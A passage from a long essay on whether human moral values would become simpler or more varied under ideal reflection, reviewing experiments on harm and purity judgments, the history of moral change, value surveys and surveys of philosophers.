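In the classic studies, Haidt and colleagues told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, in private, by mutual consent and with contraception. Most people condemned it immediately. When asked why, some said that a child might be deformed or that the family would be upset. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out these harms, people tended to withdraw their reasons but still condemn the act, a reaction that researchers call *moral dumbfounding*. Haidt argued that an intuition had produced the verdict and that people made up the talk of harm afterward to justify it.

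Schein and Gray reply that the researchers, not the participants, decided that the act was harmless. They cite work by Edward Royzman and colleagues in which participants saw substantial harm in such acts. A person can accept that a story *says* nobody will be hurt and still not believe it, and may hold a belief they can't defend in an interview.

In *Anger, disgust and presumption of harm in reaction to taboo breaking behaviours*, Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla measured how much harm participants believed taboo acts caused. They gave 94 British students three stories about sex with a corpse, consensual incest, and eating a steak grown from human cells. Each story had a version in which nobody suffered, one in which only the people involved suffered, and one in which somebody else did. Students rated the effect on other people from 1 (much more benefit than harm) to 9 (much more harm than benefit).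 Even when nobody suffered in the story, the average rating was 6.07, significantly above the midpoint of 5. Students who felt angrier saw more harm, but disgust did not predict perceived harm once the researchers accounted for anger.

This result supports Schein and Gray's claim that people see victims where researchers see none, but it also fits Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla's view that people got angry first and then looked for a harm to justify their anger.

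They tried to settle whether condemnation or perceived harm comes first by distracting people. If people make up the harm to justify condemning an act, doing so takes effort, so distracted people should perceive less harm while condemning the act just as much. Schein and Gray argue instead that people see harm in wrongdoing automatically and need effort to conclude that an act was harmless. If so, distraction shouldn't make people perceive less harm.

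In the second experiment, 194 students read about a scientist whose action either broke the taboo on eating human flesh or broke no taboo. Some had to remember a seven-digit number while they answered, and the rest only the number 1. Twelve got their number wrong and were excluded, leaving 182. When the story mentioned no harm to others, students rated the taboo act 6.39 out of 9 for wrongness and the other act 5.29, and distraction made no significant difference to this. Undistracted students also thought the taboo act did more to violate other people's rights, while distracted students showed no significant effect of this kind. This doesn't support the excuse theory, because the effect didn't differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.78).

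A third experiment, with 95 students after exclusions, did find that distraction mattered, but the published account is inconsistent about how. In the first description, the taboo increased perceived rights violations only among distracted students, which would support Schein and Gray. In the later conclusion, it did so only among undistracted students. Neither experiment is good evidence about the order of events.

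*The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* reports other evidence that people perceive harm automatically. After reading about an offensive but supposedly harmless act, such as rubbing feces on a Bible, participants saw more suffering in a child's face. If they were only inventing harms to justify their condemnation, they would have no reason to see more suffering in an unrelated child. But the effect might only mean that disturbing stories make everything look worse.

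In *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, Schein, Ritter and Gray report three studies of why people condemn some disgusting acts and not others. People who were disgusted by an act tended to condemn it, but in many cases this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for how harmful people thought the act was. The dyadic theory predicts this result, but we would see roughly the same thing if people first condemned an act and then exaggerated its harm. Schein and Gray believe that this also happens, because on their theory perceived harm and perceived wrongness reinforce each other. That is plausible, but it means that even a very strong correlation between the two cannot show that harm is the original source of moral judgment.

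Even when an act has an obvious victim, concern for the victim may not be the main source of moral condemnation. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) measured how much people disliked seeing others in pain and how much they disliked performing harmless actions that resemble harmful ones, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a fake stage knife. In four experiments, aversion to performing the actions better predicted how strongly people condemned harmful acts in moral dilemmas. People might therefore condemn a stabbing partly because they are averse to the act of stabbing itself. The dyadic theory allows for negative feelings of this kind, but the more of people's condemnation these feelings explain, the less is explained by harm.

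### Poison and urine

Another kind of experiment doesn't depend on whether anybody believes the stories. If one mechanism produces all judgments of wrongness, whether an act was accidental should matter about as much for one kind of wrong as for another. People blame someone who accidentally puts poison in a coworker's coffee much less than someone who does it on purpose. In four experiments, Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe found that intentions mattered less for impure acts. Participants thought accidentally washing one's mouth out with urine was only slightly less wrong than doing it deliberately. This suggested that people judge harm and impurity by separate processes.

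But the comparison was unfair, because drinking urine is weirder and less serious than poisoning someone, and it usually affects only the person who does it. Kupfer and colleagues matched the acts more closely. In one pair, somebody leaving a crowded elevator either farts or presses the buttons for every floor, on purpose or by accident. With 237 participants and 14 such scenarios, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of act in how much intent mattered (p = 0.079).

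Sweetman and McManus (2026), in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, repeated this study with more scenarios and a preregistered method. The 226 Americans whose answers they analyzed rated wrongness from 0 to 6. Doing something on purpose instead of by accident added about 2.4 points for the harmful acts and 1.9 for the impure ones. This half-point difference is small (0.27 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.41) but unlikely to be due to chance. Adjusting for how weird the acts seemed hardly changed it. When they reanalyzed the 2020 data with a method better suited to rating scales, the difference in that study became statistically significant too.

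In the new experiment, participants rated the impure acts 1.19 points more impure than the harmful acts, but rated the two kinds equally harmful. Schein and Gray would expect people to see harm in an impure act such as farting in an elevator. They would find it harder to explain why intent then had different effects on how wrong people judged the two kinds of act to be. Intent also had a larger effect on how harmful the harmful acts seemed, but only by 0.15 points, which doesn't look like enough to account for the half-point difference in its effect on wrongness.

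Sweetman and McManus cautiously conclude that the result fits several separate mechanisms, but also fits a single mechanism that gives intent slightly less weight in some areas than in others. Intent mattered a great deal for both kinds of act. The small difference between them makes it hard to argue for separate moral minds, and just as hard to defend a strict version of the one-template theory.

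### Whether "harm" is one thing

In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Schein and Gray claimed to have "disconfirmed moral foundations theory on its own terms". Defenders of the theory replied on the society's website, asking whether reducing all of morality to harm was too good to be true.

The answer depends largely on how broadly people use the words "harmful" and "impure". In the experiment by Sweetman and McManus, ratings of harmfulness and impurity were closely correlated (r = 0.78), so participants might have been using both words to mean little more than "bad". But people can tell the two apart. In *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts*, participants rated harm violations as more harmful than impure (5.09 versus 4.19 on average) and purity violations as more impure than harmful (5.70 versus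 4.14).

The more serious problem for a short description is how the theory defines harm. Schein and Gray count physical destruction, mental suffering and spiritual defilement as damage, and the victim can be a person, a group, an animal, a future generation or the environment. A program for harm would have to specify what damages each of them. Pain might have a short definition if science finds one, but defilement probably needs an account of what is sacred to whom, and damage to a forest needs an account of which changes make a forest worse. If those accounts share nothing but the word "harm", the theory has a single source only in the sense that a theory of "well-being" has a single value. The theory could still be right about psychology, because people may match very different acts to one loose template, but that template would not be a short description of what they care about.

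### From the generator to reflective values

Even if the dyadic theory is right and harm has a short definition, a simple rule can still produce a very long list of verdicts. Schein and Gray think people condemn an act more when the agent is more capable of planning, the victim is more capable of feeling, and the agent more clearly caused the victim damage. In an invented example, 20 kinds of agent, 50 kinds of victim and 100 ways of causing damage combine into 100,000 kinds of act. A verdict from 0 to 100 takes 7 bits, so listing one for each kind of act would take 700,000 bits. If each verdict is the product of three ratings, one for the agent, one for the victim and one for the way of causing damage, the list requires only 170 ratings, or 1,190 bits at 7 bits each, and a rule for multiplying them.

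Curry and colleagues similarly suggested in 2022 that the seven kinds of cooperation in Curry's theory combine like chemical elements. Avenging a murdered brother, for example, might combine loyalty to kin with reciprocity. Seven elements make 21 pairs and 99 larger combinations, so a few elements may be enough to produce a long list of moral ideas.

The variety of moral judgments around the world is poor evidence for the strong thesis. If much of that variety comes from people applying the same psychological source to different beliefs, idealization would remove some of it by correcting the beliefs. A Brahman who stopped believing that the son's meal affects his father's soul would no longer see a harm to condemn. Idealization is less likely to remove some other differences. Two people might agree on every fact about a forest and still disagree about whether it can be a victim. Assumptions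 about the environment, one of the clusters that Womick and colleagues found, may contain a good deal of value judgment that looks like factual belief.

The contractualist theory supports a stronger argument for simplicity. On that theory, rules such as "wait your turn" are only shortcuts for people who lack the time or ability to work out what everyone would agree to. Ideal reflection removes those limits. If people used the rules only for that reason, they would no longer need them, and one principle would replace them all.

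However, *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that computing capacity alone doesn't determine which method people use, partly because "model-free" responses keep influencing decisions. These are the habit-like evaluations that Muehlhauser and Helm expected people to give up once they understood them. If people keep a rule for reasons other than lack of time, such as having come to care about it for its own sake, extra time won't make them drop it.

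Even someone who kept only the principle of agreement would not end up with simple values, because the principle takes people's other values as inputs. Five housemates deciding who may play the piano at night have to weigh one person's love of music against another's need for sleep, and a solution they could all accept depends on how much they care about each. The principle could settle conflicts between those values without reducing their number.

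These theories also all leave out the items on Frankena's list that look more like taste than morality, such as beauty and adventure. The dyadic theory explains condemnation, but not why most people would think an empty universe lacked a great deal. Someone who cared only about avoiding harm would find nothing wrong with it.

People might also keep valuing what a generator produces without caring about the generator, just as they love their children without caring about genetic fitness. Harm is a much better candidate for endorsement than fitness, because people consciously care about it and are often glad to give it as their reason. But a generator is a weaker candidate when it explains something people value for another reason. If a psychologist showed the father who refused the pill that everyone would agree to his kind of partiality, he might be pleased, but that agreement wouldn't become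 his reason for loving his daughter.

The opposite inference, from many mechanisms to complex values, is no safer. People with six separate foundations could decide after reflection that some of them were unreliable. They might come to distrust disgust, for example, after noticing how often they had felt it toward harmless people. If they ended up trusting only care and equality, their moral views could be quite simple. Even if they kept all six, the number of foundations would add very little to the length of a description of their values. Recording a weight from 0 to 100 for each foundation takes 42 bits. Almost all the length would come from defining loyalty, purity and the rest, just as the definition of pleasure would make up most of a program for hedonism.

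### Findings that would count

More useful evidence would come from people who have understood how their own judgments work and then decided which to keep. In the case of the siblings, researchers could first make sure that participants really believe nobody was hurt, for example by asking them to bet on it or by using acts whose results they can check. They could then explain the competing theories of why people condemn such acts, give participants plenty of time, and ask whether they still condemn the siblings and whether they are content to do so.

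If nearly everyone stopped condemning sex between fictional siblings once they were sure that nobody was hurt, and did the same for disloyalty, disrespect and broken promises, that would favor a short description of morality, at least if "hurt" meant the same thing in every case. If people still held some of these judgments when they could point to no harm, and could also explain why the judgments didn't rest on an imagined agreement, that would favor the view that many values survive reflection. The test would also need acts that people care about more than the siblings' behavior. A promise to a dead friend would be a better case, because people are less likely to be embarrassed about wanting to keep it.

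Participants might also split. Even if they all agreed that nobody was hurt, understood the same theories and had the same amount of time, half might keep condemning the siblings while the other half stopped. If both groups were still satisfied with their answers years later, the length of the list would depend on who was reflecting.

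## What the history of moral change shows

An experiment on reflection could follow people for years at most, but moral history covers centuries, and some of the change came from people learning facts and hearing arguments, as they would during ideal reflection. If reflection simplifies values, people should have dropped exceptions over time and come to justify their judgments by fewer principles. If it preserves values or adds to them, people should have come to care about new things that no older value fully explains. If the result depends on who reflects, societies that began with different values should have continued to differ as much or more.

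Many moral changes don't affect the number of values. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) draws on Nicholas Rescher's classification, in which a society can gain or lose a value, spread it to more of its members, rank it higher or lower, apply it to new things, or change the standard for achieving it. Only gaining or losing a value changes how many there are, and in most famous examples of moral progress, a society applied an old value more widely.

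### Rules with fewer exceptions

The review *Moral progress* points out that two hundred years ago, the American economy thrived on slavery, women couldn't vote, and people ridiculed the idea of treating animals humanely. People later extended to slaves and women the treatment they already thought right for free men. Peter Singer calls this process the "expanding circle". His book on it opens with the historian W. E. H. Lecky's claim that people's benevolence first covers only the family, then a class, a nation and all humanity, and finally animals.

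Extending equal treatment to more people can make a moral code much shorter. Suppose a society has four castes and fifty questions about how to treat people, such as who may own land and who may testify in court. A code with a separate answer for each caste has 200 entries, while a code that treats everyone the same has 50. The society now has a simpler account of who counts, but it still has to answer all fifty questions, so its account of what is good for people is no simpler than before.

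Even that simplification may be smaller than it looks. Someone who believed in caste could have derived many of the 200 entries from a theory about purity and past lives. The distinctions look like unexplained exceptions mainly to people who no longer believe the theory. Extending concern to animals can also make a moral code longer, because people then have to work out what freedom or dignity means for a chicken.

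Jeremy Bentham's argument against punishing homosexuality is a clearer case of simplification, because a single principle led him to reject a prohibition that almost everyone around him supported. In an essay he wrote in about 1785 but never published, he examined claims that sex between men weakened them, reduced the population and made men indifferent to women. He found no good evidence for any of these harms. That left only other people's disgust, which he didn't think could justify punishment.

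Most people took much longer to change their minds. According to *Political alignment and beliefs about homosexuality*, 74% of Americans in 1972 thought sex between two adults of the same sex was "always wrong", and 33% still did in 2018.

Bentham's essay is good evidence that argument can lead someone to give up a moral rule, because all the pressure to conform favored keeping it. It is weaker evidence about what most people would do on reflection. Bentham already wanted to derive all of morality from pleasure and pain, so he was unusually willing to abandon judgments that didn't fit.

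### Arguments that almost everyone accepts

Opinion polls provide broader evidence that moral views increasingly rest on fewer kinds of reasons. Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and their colleagues developed a "moral argument theory" to explain why American opinion has become more liberal on most moral issues. As described in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022), the theory assumes that people keep hearing arguments about moral issues and are more likely to be persuaded by kinds of arguments they consider relevant. Nearly everyone considers harm, violence, fairness and liberty relevant, while loyalty, authority and purity matter mainly to conservatives. The theory predicts that the side with better arguments of the first four kinds will slowly gain support.

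To measure which side that is, the researchers ask people a moral question and have them tick the kinds of argument that justify their answer, then the kinds that someone on the other side would use. Suppose a participant thinks that harm and fairness support "yes" and that liberty supports "no". Two of the four generally accepted kinds support "yes" and one supports "no", so "yes" has an *argument advantage* of 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. Averaged over many participants, the scores are almost the same for liberals and conservatives (r = 0.92).

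These scores predict changes in opinion surprisingly well. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) describe the group's 2019 finding that, across 74 moral issues over 44 years, harm and fairness arguments explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion changed, while the arguments that appeal mainly to conservatives explained little. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* reports a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and the trend in support for 35 policies.

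Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, also tested the theory as a forecasting method. Using only data available at earlier dates, they predicted opinion in 2018 on 63 issues. Forecasts based on argument advantage, when made at least four years ahead, were clearly more accurate than assuming opinion wouldn't change, and more accurate than extending each issue's past trend.

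The theory doesn't require anybody to give up a value, even though the slow decline in the influence of loyalty, authority and purity looks like simplification. If five friends often choose a film together, and all five like comedies but only three like horror, they will mostly watch comedies. Someone who saw only the list of films might think the group was losing interest in horror, even if the three fans liked it as much as ever. Similarly, arguments that appeal to everyone can win public debates while conservatives continue to care about loyalty and purity.

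Jansson and Strimling's own experiment fits this explanation. They asked 375 Americans how much they agreed with nine moral positions, on a scale from −100 to 100, and asked again about a week later. Before answering the second time, some participants read a short argument for each position.

| Arguments read before the second answer | Average change, conservatives | Average change, liberals |
|---|---|---|
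| None | −3.5 | −3.3 |
| Harm and fairness | +5.7 | +5.6 |
| Loyalty, authority and purity | +4.5 | −5.5 |

The changes are small, but conservatives responded about equally to both kinds of argument. They had evidently not discarded loyalty, authority or purity.

Harm and fairness also leave some questions open. On a version of the measure that uses only those two, legal same-sex marriage has an advantage of 0.47, and letting white residents keep Black people out of their neighborhoods scores −0.51. But the death penalty scores −0.04, abortion for any reason −0.01 and a ban on pornography 0.00. People who judged only by harm and fairness would still need a way to decide cases where the arguments are this evenly balanced, perhaps by weighing different harms against each other. A full description of their values would include those weights.

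People's stated reasons may not be their real ones either. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes work by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues on debates about women's bodily autonomy. They found that people often appeal to harm because it persuades others, rather than because harm is their real concern. So public arguments could come to rest on fewer principles while private motives stayed as varied as before.

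Eriksson and colleagues also used two American surveys, with 4,395 and 17,653 respondents, to compare people who discuss politics often with people who seldom do. This comparison is perhaps the closest these surveys come to measuring reflection. Liberals who discussed politics more often were more likely to hold liberal opinions, especially where the argument advantage was large. Among conservatives, the amount of discussion made little difference. Discussion may not have caused the pattern among liberals, since people with firm opinions may talk more. If it did, similar amounts of discussion affected people differently depending on the values they began with, as the third view predicts.

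### Values that seem new

The best candidates for new values are ones that people in earlier centuries hardly mentioned. Nickel describes how early internet users came to value open access and informational privacy. He calls such cases *emergent* value change, because the new values don't replace anything. Many of the users were young and had never had reason to ask who should be able to see a record of everything they had written.

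The "right to be forgotten" developed in a similar way. People disliked the idea that photographs and remarks might stay online forever, and later named what they wanted instead. Once it had a name, they could argue about it and build on it.

That doesn't prove the value itself was new. Before the internet, most people's embarrassing remarks faded from memory without anybody defending a right to have them forgotten. People may always have cared about being able to start again, but only had to demand it once technology meant they could no longer take it for granted. If so, the right to be forgotten is a means to something people already valued.

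Informed consent raises the same question. Doctors commonly used to make decisions for their patients and hide bad news to protect them. Many people now think a patient should know the facts and decide, even if the doctor would choose better. One can derive much of this view from an older belief in liberty, though people valued liberty for centuries without applying it to medicine. On Rescher's classification, informed consent would then be an old value applied to a new area.

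Authenticity is harder to reduce to an older value. Honesty is the obvious candidate, but someone can honestly admit that they live by other people's expectations, and many people today would still say that their life lacks something important. Perhaps authenticity matters only because people are happier when they live by their own judgment. As with freedom, one can test this by imagining someone who is happiest living by other people's expectations, and asking whether their life lacks anything.

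Concern for wild nature may be the strongest candidate for a new value. In 1973, the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last person on Earth destroying every remaining plant and animal before dying. No human being would be worse off, but many people think it would be wrong. A hedonist can explain part of this reaction by the animals' suffering. If the last person destroys only forests, that explanation fails, and many people still object. People have revered particular groves and mountains since ancient times, so the attitude may not be wholly new. Valuing wilderness just because it is wild, without believing that a god lives there, seems more recent.

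Lists of rights have grown. France's Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen (1789) has 17 articles. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) has 30, and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights (2000) has 54, though the last four are rules for applying the others. The charter protects personal data and requires informed consent in medicine, neither of which appears in the French declaration. Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives rights to nature.

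The number of articles is a poor measure of how many values people have, though. An article can contain several rights, and people may spell out a right because they distrust the government, even if it follows from one they already had. In 1965 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraceptives because it violated a right to privacy, which the court held was implied by other rights in the Constitution, though the text never mentions it. If the court was right, adding privacy to the text would have made it longer without adding a new value.

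### What surveys and books record

The World Values Survey, which has questioned representative samples of people around the world since 1981, is the largest source of data on recent changes in values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* reports that the survey shows a general shift from "traditional" toward "secular-rational" values, and from values centered on survival toward ones centered on self-expression, as societies industrialize and then come to depend on knowledge-based work.

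Even so, national cultures have moved apart. The survey asked the same 40 questions about values in all seven of its waves up to 2022. Among the 76 countries that took part at least twice, with 406,185 respondents in total, countries' average answers became more spread out on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread between countries grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% for euthanasia and by 42% for whether obedience is an important quality in children.

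Some countries even moved in opposite directions. In Australia, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. Wealth doesn't fully explain such differences. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

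The divergence could be temporary. Jansson and Strimling note that a population moving from one consensus to another is divided during the change, especially if some groups move faster. People in many African and Asian countries have hardly changed their answers to the questions on which Western answers have changed most, and they might follow later. Strimling told Nautilus that good arguments can change opinion only where people discuss the issue, which could explain part of the delay. But a delay wouldn't explain why Pakistanis came to value obedience more.

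The use of moral words in English doesn't show a steady simplification either. *Twentieth century morality* (Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, 2019) tracked 304 moral words and word stems in English-language books from 1900 to 2007. It sorted them into general moral terms, such as "good" and "evil", and one group for each of the five original moral foundations. If morality had been shrinking to harm and fairness, words for those two should have become more common while words for loyalty, authority and purity became rarer.

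The use of each category of moral words changed differently. Words about purity fell steeply until about 1980 and then recovered, as did general moral terms. Words about loyalty to one's group became steadily more common throughout the century. Authority words peaked in the late 1960s. Harm words declined gently until about 1960 and rose sharply after 1980. The fairness words didn't rise and fall together, so the result for fairness is unreliable.

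Word counts are only a rough guide to values, because people also use moral words to reject the values those words name. The authority group includes "rebel" and "disobey", and words like these rose especially sharply as the group became more common before the late 1960s. The group's rise may therefore reflect revolt against authority as much as respect for it. Wheeler and colleagues also warn that the collection of books may contain a growing share of scientific works.

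Neither source could have detected much elaboration, because the survey comparison used the same questions for forty years and the study of books used a fixed list of words. A concern that nobody had thought to include, such as control over personal data, would not have appeared in either, so the lack of new values in these data is not evidence that none arose. Both sources could show an old value fading, though, so their failure to show simplification is informative.

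### The argument from liberal convergence

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) argues that humanity has been converging for centuries on liberalism, which he defines as a broad outlook that recognizes people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Governments once executed people for gossip or for stealing cabbages. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards. Slavery, which Aristotle defended, is now illegal everywhere.

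Huemer thinks that people who trace moral beliefs to emotion, culture or genes can't explain why so many societies have moved in the same direction. He argues that the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct and people have gradually come to see this. If he is right, moral truth has been a common influence on human values, and reflection should continue the trend.

His argument could also support simplicity, because he says that liberalism is one coherent outlook. He contrasts it with an invented view called "schliberalism", on which fetuses have rights, pleasure is good and breaking promises is permissible. Those three claims are unrelated, while equality, dignity and opposition to violence fit together. But values can fit together without following from a single principle. Liberalism also rules out coercing people without implying anything about whether they should care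 about beauty, knowledge, adventure or most of the other values on Frankena's list. Everyone could become a liberal and still value many different things.

Other philosophers dispute Huemer's explanation. In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) accepts that values have shifted globally in a broadly liberal direction but argues that this history makes more sense if there are no mind-independent moral truths.

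MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three ways the shift could have happened without people discovering anything. It could be a historical accident. Modern values might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had happened in China, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Or it might reflect economic conditions, if liberal societies do better in an industrial economy. Countries might also have conformed to avoid war and make trade easier. Many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain, for example, which means far fewer societies independently concluded that slavery was wrong than abolished it.

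They also point out that people judge moral progress by the values they inherited. Whatever direction values had taken, the people who ended up with them would probably have approved. The complexity question partly avoids this problem, since one can ask whether a moral code has become shorter without deciding whether it has become better. But modern values still influence which changes people remember and how they describe them, as when they see caste as a set of exceptions rather than part of a theory.

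By other standards, the record is much more mixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider how a total utilitarian might see it. If American women had kept having at least four children each on average, as they did until the late 19th century, more than a billion people might now be enjoying life in the United States. People also kill over 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms, which didn't exist in 1900. If utilitarianism were the short theory that reflection leads to, some of the largest changes of the past century would have been for the worse.

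Even real moral progress might have depended on something other than reflection. Slaves, women and other mistreated groups won better treatment partly by protesting, striking and organizing. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that chickens can't do any of these things. Progress has gone furthest for groups that could resist. The conclusions of impartial reflection shouldn't depend so much on whether the victims can resist, so this pattern is a reason to doubt that reflection caused most of the progress.

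### Beings that dropped out of the circle

The moral circle has also narrowed in some respects. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that people notice when the circle grows but overlook the beings that have dropped out of it. In Herodotus, an Athenian messenger meets the god Pan on the road, and Pan complains that the city has neglected him. The Athenians make amends when they hear this. Gods owned property, received food and art, and influenced decisions of state. Almost nobody in the West now considers what Pan wants, and few people would count him among those whom moral progress has left behind.

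Gwern's other examples include graves, family estates, fetuses, prisoners and sacred animals. Medieval courts put insects and rats on trial and sometimes acquitted them, while modern farms give animals far less formal consideration. Attitudes to abortion and infanticide have gone from acceptance to prohibition to permission again, which looks more like a cycle or a random walk than a trend.

Many of these changes in who counts are really changes in factual belief. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who said that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them. A man who sets no mousetraps because he thinks the house has no mice isn't being humane. Similarly, someone who ignores Pan because they don't believe Pan exists hasn't become less generous toward gods.

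The loss of belief in the gods is good evidence of values becoming simpler, even though it narrowed the moral circle. A full account of what a pious Athenian cared about would have to include many gods, each with its own temples, festivals and grievances. If those gods don't exist, idealization would remove most of these concerns, just as it would remove Fred's request for the wrong box.

But this explanation doesn't cover everything. Gwern observes that religious people today give their gods much less weight than the Greeks did. Japan preserves temples on sacred sites if they pay for themselves and don't block housing projects. If believers still think the gods exist but no longer do much for them, their priorities have changed, not just their beliefs about the facts. Prisoners are a different case, since nobody doubts that they exist.

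### Contraception

The spread of contraception shows how hard it is to separate reflection from other causes of moral change. Nickel describes the usual account, in which Western societies moved from valuing chastity and fidelity to valuing sexual freedom and expression. He lists pressures within morality, such as the need for consistency and the rejection of oppression, and outside causes, including women's work in wartime, the contraceptive pill and the declining authority of religion.

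Argument played some part in changing views on contraception. Anglican bishops accepted it in limited circumstances in 1930, thirty years before the pill went on sale in the United States as a contraceptive, so the pill can't explain their decision. But in 1968 the Pope upheld the Catholic ban on artificial contraception, although most members of the church's own advisory commission had favored a change. The two churches had heard much the same arguments but gave different weight to tradition.

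Behavior also changed before most of the public debate about contraception. The average number of children per American woman fell below four in the late 19th century, long before the pill. Couples evidently found ways to have smaller families while many of their churches still condemned contraception. Some of the later arguments may have justified what people were already doing.

Not everyone went through the same change. Many evangelicals didn't adopt the new sexual values. Nickel points out that many Black Americans also had a different history. Slaveholders had controlled their ancestors' reproduction, and their own control over it after emancipation was recent and insecure, so forced sterilization and the promotion of birth control could look like new attempts to take that control away. Nickel calls this variation between groups *differential* value change. A description of American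 sexual morality that covered all these groups might well have grown longer, even if each group's own values had become simpler.

The new morality isn't obviously shorter for any one person either. "Have sex only within marriage, and never prevent conception" and "Anything is fine between consenting adults" are both short, but both need further rules to apply them. The churches needed many lines to define a valid marriage. People now need to know what counts as consent, at what age someone can give it, and whether it is valid if one person employs the other. They also disagree about what partners must tell each other.

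The argument scores described earlier show the same unevenness. Harm and fairness arguments favor giving teenagers access to birth control without their parents' approval (0.24). They count against the view that sex before marriage is wrong (−0.12), but they support the view that adultery is wrong (0.13). They are almost evenly balanced on whether sex between people aged 14 to 16 is wrong (−0.02). A person who relied on fewer kinds of reasons could therefore need a more detailed set of rules.

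The pill was also close to a real-life test of whether people valued chastity for its own sake. One reason to avoid sex before marriage was the risk of pregnancy, and the pill let people avoid pregnancy without chastity, which made it a "third option" of the kind Yudkowsky recommends looking for. Many people then stopped caring much about chastity, which suggests that they had valued it largely as a means. Others went on valuing it when the risk was small, as one would expect if they valued it for itself or for religious reasons. The test is imperfect because other things also changed in those decades, but people did respond differently to the same new fact.

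## What people and AI models do when they reflect

Reflection is hard to separate from other causes of moral change in history. It is easier to isolate in individuals, because researchers can study people who have already thought hard about their values or ask volunteers to do so. But nobody has observed ideal reflection, and the reflection that has been studied ranges from whole philosophical careers to a few minutes with a questionnaire.

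### Where people start

*Valuism* (Greenberg and Ace, 2023) describes a test that gives a rough baseline. Test-takers read an explanation of the difference between intrinsic (terminal) and instrumental values, then rate 92 possible values from −1 (something they don't value) to 5 (an incredibly important intrinsic value). Greenberg and Ace say that most people have more than one intrinsic value. They cite results from 2,106 people who finished the test and sort the possible values into 22 categories.

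These results describe present preferences and may well overstate how many values people have. People who look for a test of their values are unusual, and a list of 92 suggestions may prompt them to claim some they would never have thought of. They can also mistake a means for an end, like Greenberg and Ace's imaginary Althea, who realizes that she values freedom only for the happiness it brings. If most people are like Althea, reflection would make their lists much shorter.

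Spencer Greenberg's list of values grew longer as he reflected. In his early twenties he was a utilitarian who thought that only the total well-being of conscious beings mattered. He then decided that there are no objective moral truths and began to ask what he actually valued. He now names nine of his most important values, including the happiness of all conscious beings, the happiness of his loved ones, honesty and keeping his commitments. This fits Zhao's argument, since someone who gives up moral realism loses the main reason to prefer a simple theory. But it is only one case, and other people have become utilitarians through reflection.

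### What philosophers conclude

Few people have reflected on values for longer than professional philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take a 2020 survey, and 1,785 completed it (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). Three of its questions bear directly on whether reflection leads to one value or many.

| Question | Answer | Accept or lean toward |
|---|---|---|
| Which moral theory is right? | Virtue ethics | 37.0% |
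| | Deontology | 32.1% |
| | Consequentialism | 30.6% |
| What makes a life go well? | Several objective goods | 53.2% |
| | Getting what one wants | 18.6% |
| | Pleasure or other experiences | 12.7% |
| Would you enter the experience machine? | No | 76.9% |
| | Yes | 13.3% |

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists by duties, and virtue ethicists by the character they express. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* lists 1,741 respondents to the question about moral theories. Respondents could accept more than one theory, and the table leaves out "other" answers.

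About one philosopher in eight thinks that only experiences make a life go well. Of these answers, that is the closest to a short description of what is good for people. About half think that several things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Consequentialism is more popular than hedonism, but a consequentialist can value everything on Frankena's list.

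Among philosophers who answered yes or no, specialists in value theory were less likely than others to say they would enter the experience machine (12.9% versus 16.4%). But specialists in normative ethics are more likely than other philosophers to think that morality has general principles (75.9% versus 58.6%) and to favor deontology. Together, these answers fit a view like Ross's, which has a short list of general duties. The list stays short only if people can weigh the duties against each other without a separate verdict for each conflict.

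Expertise may not have caused these differences. In the same survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion endorsed theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers, presumably largely because believers choose that field.

Following the same people over time partly avoids this problem. Philosophers who took the survey in both 2009 and 2020 did not move closer to a single principle after eleven more years of work. Their views on most questions hardly changed, but the share choosing only consequentialism fell from 29.4% to 23.7%, while the share choosing only virtue ethics rose from 16.0% to 18.7%. The 2020 form made it easier to accept several theories at once, which may explain part of the fall, but consequentialism also declined relative to its rivals.

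Philosophers haven't settled into a few camps either. Bourget and Chalmers found that the ten answers that best predicted all the others explained only 11.9% of the variation. This is weak evidence about values, since most of the questions had nothing to do with ethics, but it doesn't suggest that long reflection sorts people into a handful of shared outlooks.

Philosophers are far from ideal reflection. They lack the facts that a finished science of pleasure would supply, and their conclusions may not match what they want. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. Ethicists held somewhat stricter views on some issues, such as eating meat and giving to charity, but they did not behave significantly better on any of the eight issues studied. Idealization might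 give such conclusions more control over behavior, as Dai suggested, or it might show that the ethicists never cared much about them.

### Refusing to push, then refusing to switch

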